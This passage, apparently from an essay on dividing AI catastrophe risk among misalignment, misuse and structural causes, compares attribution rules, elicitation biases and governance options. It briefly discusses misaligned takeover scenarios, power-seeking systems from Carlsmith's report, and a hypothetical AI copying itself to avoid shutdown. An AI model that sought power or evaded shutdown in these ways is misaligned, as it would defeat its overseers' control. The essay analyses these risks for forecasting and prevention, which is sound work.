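A measure from computer science also applies to the March takeover with a backup in June. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If Mr. B wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

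These degrees don't have to add up to 1, and in the close election they add up to 6. In the hundred-futures example, each cause was necessary in every future where it was a cause, so it has a degree of 1 in each of those futures. Adding these up gives 65, 30 and 65, the same as the removal effects. The two measures differ when there is a backup cause. The March takeover would depend on the misaligned model after one change, removing the sect's diseases, so the model has a degree of 1/2. The sect has a degree of 0 because its diseases never had the chance to kill anyone.

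Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. They acknowledge that Suzy's degree of responsibility can be 1/2 or 1, depending on how someone models the throws and which hypothetical changes count as reasonable.

An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should expect before acting, given what it believes. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Ten AI companies would be in the same position if each released a model, knowing that exactly one of the ten models was dangerous but not which one. Blame can also depend on what an agent should have known, as with a doctor who never looked up a drug's side effects.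 Neither degree of responsibility nor degree of blame determines moral guilt, because both leave out the agent's intentions and available alternatives.

People seem to assign responsibility roughly according to Chockler and Halpern's measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did. Forecasters who divide risk by intuition may therefore be giving less weight to a cause when another would have produced the catastrophe anyway, without realizing that they are following a rule.

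### Importance measures from reactor safety

To find which parts matter most to a plant's safety, engineers often start with minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that make the system fail. The groups in the hundred-futures example, such as misalignment alone or misuse with structural causes, are much like cut sets.

*On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) describes Fussell's measure, now usually called Fussell-Vesely importance. It is the probability that at least one complete cut set contains the component, given that the system has failed. The result for the example is again 65, 30, 65. With a backup, the measure differs from removal effects and degrees of responsibility because the misaligned model and the sect each form a complete cut set by June, so each counts in full.

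Rausand describes Birnbaum's measure in *System Reliability Theory* as the rate at which a system's reliability changes with the reliability of one component. For AI, it is how much total risk changes with a small change in how common a cause is. The example doesn't include the frequency of each cause, so suppose that dangerous misalignment is present in 500 of the 1,000 futures and a serious attempt at misuse in 100, each independently of everything else. Misalignment then raises the risk by 13 percentage points, from 3.5% to 16.5%, and misuse raises it by 30, from 7% to 37%.

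Misuse matters more than twice as much by Birnbaum's measure, although it contributes to fewer than half as many catastrophes. It occurs less often but is more likely to lead to catastrophe when it does. Multiplying each cause's Birnbaum figure by its frequency gives the removal effects, 6.5 and 3 percentage points. A forecaster who expects a policy to make misuse slightly rarer should use the Birnbaum figure, because reducing the frequency of attempts by one percentage point would lower total risk by 0.3 points.

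Regulators use these measures to decide which equipment needs special treatment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, names Fussell-Vesely and "risk achievement worth" as the common ones. Risk achievement worth is the risk if a component had certainly failed, divided by the present risk. With the invented frequencies, it is 3.7 for misuse (37 ÷ 10) and 1.65 for misalignment. The committee considered the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary and warned that components that look unimportant individually may be important as a group.

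Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished a safety feature's importance for reducing risk further from its importance for keeping risk at its present level. Shares of AI risk don't measure the second kind of importance. If good security at one laboratory currently prevents every theft, theft's share of the risk is zero, even though the security may be indispensable.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also studied a measure that credits each system failure to the last component to fail. A component that always fails early gets no credit, even if its failure was necessary. They proved that this measure equals the Shapley value if nobody repairs anything and every order of failure is equally likely. So the last-actor rule and the Shapley share differ mainly because conditions usually come before acts. If the race and the hidden goal were equally likely to come last, each would do so in about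 20 of their 40 joint futures.

### Four demands on a rule

Most people who ask for a split would like it to meet four demands:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Like causes get like shares: if two causes make the same difference in every combination, neither gets more.
- Subdividing a category leaves the other shares unchanged, and the parts add up to the old share.
- A cause's share predicts how much risk would go if the cause did.

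| Rule | Result | Adds up to 100 | Treats like causes alike | Survives subdivision | Predicts prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | 60, 30, 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Only for misuse |
| Earliest condition | 20, 15, 65 | Yes | No | Yes | Only for structure |
| Sole cause | 20, 10, 10 | No (40) | Yes | No | Only once the other causes have gone |
| Shapley share | 42.5, 20, 37.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
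| Removal effect | 65, 30, 65 | No (160) | Yes | No | Yes, for one cause at a time |

The Shapley share fails on subdivision because splitting one cause changes the shares of the others. Suppose someone splits structural causes into competition between companies and weak government oversight, and both were necessary wherever structure was. The 40 futures that needed misalignment and structure now have three causes, so misalignment gets a third of them instead of half. Its share drops from 42.5 to about 35.8 (20 + 13.3 + 2.5). Misuse drops from 20 to 17.5, and the two structural causes together rise from 37.5 to 46.7, overtaking misalignment even though only the list of causes has changed.

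Sempere found the same thing in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity sends reminders that get another 500,000 people vaccinated at government clinics. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one agent, but 45,454 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

Splitting a category can also shrink its total share, if the parts are interchangeable. Sempere considers an organisation with one post and three applicants who could do the job equally well. The organisation gets 75% of the value and each applicant 8.3%. If the three applied as a single agent, they would get 50% instead of 25%. Similarly, a forecaster who lists three terrorist groups, any of which would have robbed the same badly guarded company, will attribute more of the catastrophe to bad security than one who lists "terrorists" as a single cause.

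A cleverer rule would not avoid this problem. If a catastrophe needed both misalignment and one structural cause, any rule whose shares add up to the total and that gives like causes like shares must assign half to each. If the structural cause is then split into two necessary parts, there are three causes that the rule has no basis for distinguishing. Each gets a third, so misalignment's share falls by a sixth of the catastrophe. The first three demands are therefore inconsistent. Sempere outlines a similar impossibility theorem and supposes that it isn't original. Shares that add up to the total also can't predict how much removing each cause would prevent when those removal effects sum to something else, as they do in the example, where they sum to 160.

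The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, partly avoids this problem. It gives equal weight to every combination of the other causes, rather than every order. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip note that it equals Birnbaum's measure when every component has an even chance of having failed. For the original three causes, it gives the same 42.5, 20 and 37.5. After the split, the two structural causes still have 37.5 between them, so nobody gains by subdividing their own category. But misalignment falls to 32.5 and misuse to 16.25, so the total is only 86.25.

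### Which rule for which purpose

A public record of incidents, or a survey that asks for one primary cause, needs a priority rule. The earliest-condition rule suits people who study how dangerous situations build up, and the last-actor rule suits those who have to decide whom to sue or prosecute. In either case, the ranking has to appear next to the result. Degrees of responsibility and blame are better than any share for judging the conduct of one company or person, because they don't fall to zero just because somebody else would have done the same thing.

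For prevention, the right figure is the removal effect, or Birnbaum's measure if a policy only makes a cause rarer. The section "From shares to technical and governance work" explains how to use them to set priorities. Someone who wants to claim as little as possible can give a range from the sole-cause figure to the removal effect, such as 20 to 65 for misalignment.

The Shapley share is the best of these rules for dividing one total among causes that acted together. The shares sum to the total, they don't depend on an arbitrary ranking, and for most purposes the rule amounts to splitting joint cases equally, which people can do in their heads. But the shares are only meaningful for a list of causes fixed in advance, so numbers from forecasters with different lists aren't comparable.

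Publishing the groups themselves is better still. A reader can work out the result of every rule in the table above from the six numbers in the hundred-futures example, but can't recover those six numbers from 42.5, 20 and 37.5.

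## How to elicit a consistent split

Forecasters' estimates for the groups in a table like the hundred-futures example depend partly on the list of options they are shown, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

### What people forget when a list is short

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 hypothetical failures belonged to each branch. Others did the same with three branches missing.

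People with the full diagram put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and vandalism. People whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They gave most of the rest to the remaining branches, so the battery rose from 26 cases to 43. Experienced mechanics did better, but moved only about half as many cases to "all other problems" as they should have.

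*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems more probable when it lists the possibilities it contains. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States is due to natural causes at 58%. Other participants gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. To rule out the possibility that people were taking the mention of a cause as a hint that it was likely, Tversky and Koehler ran a test in which the possibilities were chosen arbitrarily. They asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

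Experts make the same error in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that she had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. Those with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

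So the effect remains even when answers must add up to 100%. The rule only ensures that whatever one option gains, the others lose.

Without such a rule, the total can be far too high. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv to each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes for a man with a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer, which add up to 164%. The Delphi panel also rated its 24 AI risks separately, so its high total may come partly from this effect and partly from real overlaps.

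Probabilities added up much better when a question had only two possible answers. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave the same man a 21% chance of dying there, for a total of 99%.

### The pull towards equal shares

A second bias makes answers too even. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people start by giving every option on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. For example, people start near one half when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, because there seem to be two possibilities, but near one seventh for each day when asked which day will be hottest.

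Fox and Clemen ran five studies. The first two showed that answers depend on how the list divides the possibilities, both for separate events and for continuous quantities. The next two found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject. The fifth found the effect even among leading experts in decision analysis, who advise others on such estimates for a living. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich, mostly found the same effect, but it was weaker than in the original, and two of the tests did not consistently support it.

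A simple model shows what this could do to a split of AI risk. Suppose that a forecaster's answer is a weighted average of an equal share and what they believe:

answer = w × (1 ÷ number of options) + (1 − w) × belief.

Suppose the forecaster believes the hundred-futures table, w is 0.3 (an invented value), and the list contains all seven combinations of the three causes. The largest group, which needed misalignment and structural causes, shrinks from 40 futures to about 32. The group that needed all three causes, which the forecaster believes is empty, gets about 4. Misuse gains the most. Its Shapley share rises from 20% to 24%, and the number of futures that needed it rises from 30 to 38. Merely listing a combination that a forecaster considers nearly impossible will make it look more likely.

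### Six options in the 2020 survey

In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%. An equal division over six options would give each 16.7%. Three of the six were kinds of AI takeover, so an equal division would give takeover 50%, which is what the median respondent gave it. This is a reason to be more careful with the finding that specialists assigned about half of the risk to misalignment.

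Yet hardly any respondents divided the probability equally. 96% gave at least one option 10% or less, and 77% gave at least one 5% or less. For the single hostile system, answers differed from the mean by 13 percentage points on average, compared with zero if everyone had divided equally and about 28 if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Six such camps would also produce a mean of 16.7% for every option, without any bias, so means near one sixth are weak evidence that people had no real opinions.

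Uneven answers don't rule out the bias either. With w at 0.3, a respondent who believed that one scenario deserved 60% would have reported 47%, which still looks like a firm opinion. "Something else" received 25% on average, more than an equal share, but it might have received more if the researchers had named some of the scenarios in it. They could have tested for the bias by giving a random half of the respondents a list that merged the three takeover scenarios into one option. If takeover had still received about half of the probability, the number of options would not explain its large share.

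Respondents had to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among scenarios, so a full set of answers should have added up to 100%. But the researchers asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This may explain why the means for war and misuse are each at least 15%, or at least 30% together, while the averages that add up to 100% give the two only 26%. Counting a skipped scenario as zero, for instance, would lower its average.

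### Carlsmith's chain

A forecaster can build the shares from smaller judgements instead of estimating them directly. The best-known attempt for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on systems that seek power in ways their developers did not intend. It breaks the risk from such systems by 2070 into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
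|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
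| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The six probabilities give a total risk of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. They don't divide that risk among the three causes, because the chain describes only one pathway and leaves out misuse by people with obedient systems. Structural causes appear most clearly in the second and third premises, where people have reasons to build and deploy dangerous systems. But every catastrophe in the chain needs all six premises, so removing any one would prevent all of the risk.

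In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter raised the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who split a claim into many steps may be a little too doubtful about each one, and they may overlook ways to reach the same outcome that skip a step. If each of six probabilities is too low by a tenth of its value, their product is too low by almost half. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added a version of the argument with fewer premises and another framed in terms of the probability that things go well. He also raised his estimate by a percentage point or two for scenarios that the steps don't cover, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

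Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, by listing several paths to disaster, none of them very improbable, and concluding too quickly that disaster is likely. Tversky and Koehler's results suggest the same. A forecaster who estimates misalignment with a long chain of steps and misuse with a long list of possible attackers could therefore get a low share for misalignment only because the methods differ.

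### Fault trees and networks

A fault tree can represent several pathways to an outcome at once. It works backwards from the outcome through two kinds of junction, one where any of several events is enough and one where all of them must happen. The user supplies probabilities for the events at the ends of the branches and specifies which of them depend on each other. The tree then gives the probability of the outcome and the minimal cut sets that reactor engineers use. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis*, from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a computer program that ranks events and cut sets by importance.

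In a tree for the hundred-futures example, structural causes would appear on three branches: alone, with misalignment and with misuse. Removing structural causes would remove all three branches and prevent 65 catastrophes. A tree can therefore produce a split under any of the attribution rules if its user knows how often each combination occurs. It is less suited to conditions such as competition, which can vary in strength and may influence many events without being necessary for any of them.

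A Bayesian network handles those conditions better. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each event or condition with the things it influences, and each item has a table of probabilities for every state of the items that influence it. Suppose that governments are alarmed about AI in half of all futures. A race between companies happens in 20% of the futures with alarmed governments and in 80% of the others. The risk of catastrophe is as follows:

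| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Governments alarmed | 2% | 4% |
| Governments not alarmed | 8% | 20% |

Total risk is 10%. Ending the race everywhere while leaving governments as they were would lower it to 5%, the average of 2% with alarmed governments and 8% without, so the removal effect is 50%. Risk is only 3.2% in the futures that happen to have no race, because governments are alarmed in four fifths of them and the alarm itself makes those futures safer. Using that 3.2% to calculate the removal effect would wrongly give 68%. Forecasters can easily make this mistake without a network, by picturing a typical world without a race and forgetting that it would be better in other ways too.

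The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary in 2022, applied this approach to AI. Its members mapped how the main hypotheses in the debate relate to one another, for example how the speed of progress affects the chance of noticing a misaligned system in time. Such a map can show that two pathways share a cause. The published work was mostly qualitative and left much of the work of collecting probabilities for later, so it does not give a split.

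### Questions that would change a forecast

Conditional trees are simplified Bayesian networks of questions that people can settle within a few years. In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then said how each answer would affect their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

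Suppose a forecaster puts total risk at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that tests will catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown. The forecaster would raise the risk estimate to 30% if that happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. "Informative" refers to the size of the expected change, which here is 20% of 20 points plus 80% of 5 points, or 8 points. (The study used a more refined measure.) This measure is useful for deciding what to watch, but it isn't the share of risk due to self-copying systems, because a warning sign can be very informative without causing any of the risk.

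In its adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most informative questions for people worried about AI tended to concern alignment, while those for sceptics tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The researchers didn't know how the answers to different questions were correlated, so they could not say how people would react if several events happened together. Anyone who wants to divide joint cases needs that information.

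Recent work on pathways describes mechanisms in more detail than it does probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. For each risk, it identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them. It also describes the risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or several are involved. The paper identifies places where someone could intervene but gives no probabilities.

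Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction, but they warn anyone who does that competition is not always a separate starting point. It often works through other mechanisms, by affecting how carefully companies test a system or when they release it. A model that gives competition its own branch may therefore miss most of its influence. The calculation behind the 17.42% estimate, by contrast, includes many numbers but does not separate the pathways.

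### Asking for the combinations

A split requires knowing how often each combination of causes would be necessary, but none of these methods involves asking people that directly. With three causes, asking takes about a dozen questions.

The first step is to write down the outcome, the date and the definitions. Here the outcome is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, whatever governments do. The definitions should settle borderline cases, such as a model that secretly serves one executive, and explain what it means for a catastrophe to have "needed" a cause.

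Next the forecaster estimates total risk, say 10%, then imagines 100 futures in which the catastrophe happens and sorts them by the causes each one needed. Counting futures is better than giving percentages because, as Tversky and Koehler found, people's totals exceed 100% by less when they judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities.

There are seven combinations, plus an eighth group for catastrophes that needed none of the three causes. Given how well two-way questions worked in Toronto, it makes sense to get there by a series of them:

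| Futures considered | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Did it need misalignment? | 65 | 35 |
| The 65 that needed misalignment | Did it also need a structural cause? | 40 | 25 |
| The 40 that needed both | Did it also need misuse? | 0 | 40 |
| The 25 that needed misalignment but no structural cause | Did it also need misuse? | 5 | 20 |
| The 35 that did not need misalignment | Did it need a structural cause? | 25 | 10 |
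| The 25 that needed a structural cause but not misalignment | Did it also need misuse? | 15 | 10 |
| The 10 that needed neither | Did it need misuse? | 10 | 0 |

The answers reproduce the hundred-futures example. People may still anchor on 50% for each question, so a cautious interviewer would also show the forecaster the eight resulting groups and ask whether any looks too large or too small.

The interviewer should ask the removal questions separately, preferably on another day, so that the forecaster doesn't just calculate the answers. The first question is how likely the outcome would be if every AI system pursued only the ends its developers and users intended, and everything else ran its course. The second is how likely it would be if nobody deliberately used AI for serious harm. The third has to describe a particular change, such as a working agreement on the pace of development,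 because "no structural causes" is too vague to imagine. That change should have the same boundaries as the table's category of structural causes, because the two answers aren't comparable if it is narrower.

Suppose the forecaster answers 4.8% for misalignment, 6% for misuse and 5% for structural causes.

### Checking the answers

Catastrophes that did not need a particular cause would still happen without it, so the groups set a lower limit for each answer. The limits are 3.5% for misalignment, 7% for misuse and 3.5% for structural causes.

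The answer for misalignment is 1.3 points above its limit. This could be an error, but the forecaster explains that 13 of the 65 futures saved would suffer another catastrophe by 2100. The 1.5-point excess for structural causes has a similar explanation. An answer could even be higher than the original 10% if the forecaster thought one danger protects people from another. For example, obvious misalignment might deter coups.

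The 6% for misuse is inconsistent with the other answers, because the forecaster said that only 30 catastrophes needed misuse, and preventing all 30 would still leave 7%. Either more of the catastrophes needed misuse, or removing it would help less than the forecaster thought. The forecaster realizes that they had pictured a world with less rivalry between countries as well as no terrorists, and changes the answer to 7.2%.

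After this correction, the forecaster can publish the six groups that contain any futures, together with the shares they imply:

| Percentage of total risk | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes that needed only this cause | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share | 42.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Catastrophes that needed this cause | 65 | 30 | 65 |
| Fall in total risk without it, allowing for later catastrophes | 52 | 28 | 50 |

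A forecaster who has to give one split can use the Shapley shares. The groups alone don't determine the last row, so it required the separate questions.

The procedure can expose contradictions in a forecaster's answers and show where two forecasters disagree. For example, two people who report misalignment shares of 40% and 60% may find that they differ only on how many misaligned takeovers would also require a race. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and a forecaster who knows nothing about AI could pass every check.

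Panel organisers can also test the wording of their questions. In the surveys of AI researchers described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent randomly received one of three similar questions about existential risk. The 2023 medians were all 5% or 10%, so the wording made little difference. A panel could do the same with different lists of causes, or ask half of its members the removal questions first. Careful design may not be enough, though. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found that people's answers still stayed too close to the numbers in front of them, and proposed statistical corrections to apply afterwards.

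### What it costs

The eighth group, for catastrophes that needed none of the three causes, is empty in the example. The car experiment suggests that many forecasters would leave it too small. Redelmeier and colleagues had no simple cure for this, but they recommended breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For example, an interviewer could mention accidental errors by AI systems that run power grids or missile warnings, then ask for other examples.

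If the forecaster thinks of a danger they had left out, their estimate of total risk should usually rise. If mistakes add 5 catastrophic futures to the original 100, total risk becomes 10.5%, and misalignment's Shapley share falls from 42.5% to about 40.5%. To keep the total at 10%, the forecaster has to remove 5 of the original 100 futures, and should say which earlier estimate was too high.

The procedure quickly becomes impractical as the number of causes grows. With n causes there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four causes and 31 for five. For the 24 risks in the MIT repository there would be nearly 17 million. In the discussion of the *survey on ai existential risk scenarios*, someone described the same problem in a related project that combined several features of possible futures, such as the speed of progress. Each feature had three or four settings, which produced tens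 of millions of combinations without a ranking to narrow them down. Anyone who wants more than about four causes will have to leave out combinations that seem negligible, or use a Bayesian network and accept its assumptions about which causes are independent.

Forecasters need time to think about even a few questions, and those who rush are likely to fall back on equal shares. A dozen questions need far less time than the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, in which the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and neither group moved much towards the other. The smallest shares are the hardest to estimate, because if total risk is 10%, 5 out of 100 catastrophic futures represent a probability of 0.5%.

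A shorter questionnaire could ask only how many of the 100 catastrophes needed each cause. Answers of 65 for misalignment, 30 for misuse and 65 for structural causes add up to 160, so many of the catastrophes needed more than one cause. But even if every catastrophe needed at least one of the three, the Shapley share for misuse could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. It would be 10% if all 30 misuse catastrophes also needed both other causes, and 30% if none of them needed either.

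## From shares to technical and governance work

Many people ask for a split because they want to know what to work on. They reason that if most AI risk comes from misalignment, most of the money and talent should go to technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that if most of the risk is structural, most should go to governance, meaning laws, treaties, standards and the rules that companies set for themselves.

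This inference relies on three assumptions:

- A cause's share is the part of total risk that work on the cause could prevent.
- Each cause has its own kind of work, so technical research deals with misalignment and governance deals with structural causes.
- The same amount of effort removes the same fraction of any cause.

Joint cases undermine the assumption about preventable risk. In the hundred-futures example, the last-actor rule gives structural causes a 10% share, yet removing them would prevent 65 of the 100 catastrophes. Treating that share as a ceiling would badly underrate governance. The earliest-condition rule instead understates misalignment, giving it 20% when removing it would also prevent 65. A cause's share equals the risk that removing it would prevent if every catastrophe needed only one cause and no other catastrophe would have followed in its place. An ordinary split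 is a better guide the closer the world is to meeting those conditions.

### Laws that reduce misalignment

The risk of a misaligned takeover may depend heavily on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations in which developers might reach very capable AI. The situations differ in how much political will supports safety, and therefore in lead time, which is how long the leading developers can spend on safety before somebody overtakes them.

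| Plan | Support for safety | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | Spend about ten years on slow, controlled progress with heavy investment in safety |
| B | The US government secures a lead | Spend one to three years on focused safety work |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its own lead | Spend two to nine months on misalignment, then hand further work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily |
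| D | A small team inside a company, with little backing | Use limited computing power to get safety research done and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost none | Very little, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. If political will accounts for the whole gap, moving from Plan E to Plan A would remove 68 of the 75 percentage points, or about 90% of the risk. A forecaster who sorts by cause would put nearly all of these takeovers under misalignment, and might overlook how much governance could reduce the risk.

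The gap is probably larger than the effect, because governments that agree on a ten-year programme have probably seen something alarming, and the same warning would make engineers more careful whatever the governments did. Even half of the gap would be 34 percentage points.

An older forum post, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, proposes four kinds of work against misalignment: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. Only alignment research fits the simple view that a technical problem calls for technical work. The post adds that people working on existential risk seemed to put little emphasis on standards and security, and that many of them thought careful AI projects did more harm than good.

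Recent proposals would use the law directly against loss of control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Requiring developers to hold a model back is a matter of governance.

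*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the legislation Amodei wants. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block training as well as release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

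One way to slow self-improvement is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

Amodei wants a law for a structural reason. Even if most companies operate safely, he writes, one defector is enough to put the public at risk. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that makes both misuse and loss of control more acute. The law would bind Amodei's own company along with its competitors, so his support is weak evidence that it would work. But the proposal shows how a single law could act on all three causes. The same testers would look for models that help with bioweapons and models that might escape control,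 and a slower pace would relieve some of the competitive pressure.

### Engineering against misuse

Misuse begins with a person's intentions, but many of the defences against it are technical. Shah and colleagues describe how developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who try to get around the refusals, and restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Developers can also protect the model from theft, partly by limiting how many employees can access it on their own. Removing a dangerous capability from the model would be better still, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that without damaging useful abilities.

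Some of this work also helps against misalignment. In case training fails to produce an aligned model, Shah and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access as a second line of defence. A company that builds good monitoring for hostile users has therefore built part of what it needs to monitor a hostile model. In the hundred-futures example, such monitoring could prevent some catastrophes in every group except the one that needed only structural causes.

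Technical research can make governance easier too. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers learn to align models with any target they choose, regulators can set requirements that are hard to state precisely. For example, a government might want AI systems to refuse plainly unconstitutional orders. A law requiring this would achieve little if no company knew how to build a compliant system.

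Other work strengthens society's defences rather than acting on the model or its developer. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that combines legal duties for developers with public and private investment in resilience, which would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Better defences against disease would help whether the attacker was a sect or a misaligned system. It would be hard to assign this investment to a single cause, and a funder does not need to do so.

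*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts in the Delphi study gave AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, but they were not asked to match causes with kinds of work.

### The value of one more unit of work

Funders and researchers decide where to put the next million dollars or the next year of somebody's time. What matters for that decision is how much one more unit of each kind of work lowers expected loss:

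value of a unit = sum over all pathways of (fall in probability × loss if the catastrophe happens).

The sum covers every pathway because a project may reduce the risk from several and increase the risk from others. Better alignment, for example, might make it easier for a president to stage a coup with obedient machines, and that added risk counts against the project.

The hundred-futures example treats all the catastrophes as equally bad, so only the number prevented matters. Suppose a research programme halves misalignment, meaning that each catastrophe that needed misalignment now has an even chance of not happening. On average, it prevents half of those 65 catastrophes, or 32.5. A treaty that halves structural causes in the same way also prevents 32.5. A funder who weighted the two by their last-actor shares, 60% and 10%, would insist that the treaty cost no more than a sixth as much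 as the research, although they do equal good.

If both measures go ahead and succeed independently, they prevent 55 catastrophes, not 65. The 40 futures that needed both causes end in catastrophe only when both measures fail, which happens in a quarter of them, so 30 avoid catastrophe. Half of the 50 futures that needed just one of the two causes also avoid it, which adds 25. Whichever measure comes second therefore prevents 22.5 more catastrophes.

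The same arithmetic shows how priorities shift as work proceeds. This table gives the number of additional catastrophes the next step would prevent.

| Next step | Before any work | After halving misalignment | After halving misalignment and structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve misalignment, or halve it again | 32.5 | 16.25 | 11.25 |
| Halve structural causes, or halve them again | 32.5 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
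| Halve misuse | 15 | 13.75 | 10 |

Work on misuse is at first less than half as valuable as the alternatives, but it ends up almost as valuable. A funder large enough to halve the risk from one cause should therefore expect to divide its money among causes, even if one accounts for by far the largest share of the risk.

Whether the research and the treaty succeed independently matters here too. Both might succeed mainly where companies are careful anyway. If they save the same 20 of the 40 joint futures, together they prevent only 45 catastrophes, and the second measure adds 12.5. If each succeeds exactly where the other fails, they prevent 65, the full sum of what each would prevent alone.

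### When each kind of work needs the other

In these calculations, either measure can prevent a joint catastrophe on its own. In practice, one often depends on the other. In the story of the racing companies, six more months would have saved everyone because the engineers could have repaired the model in that time. If they hadn't known how to repair it, the extra time would only have delayed the catastrophe.

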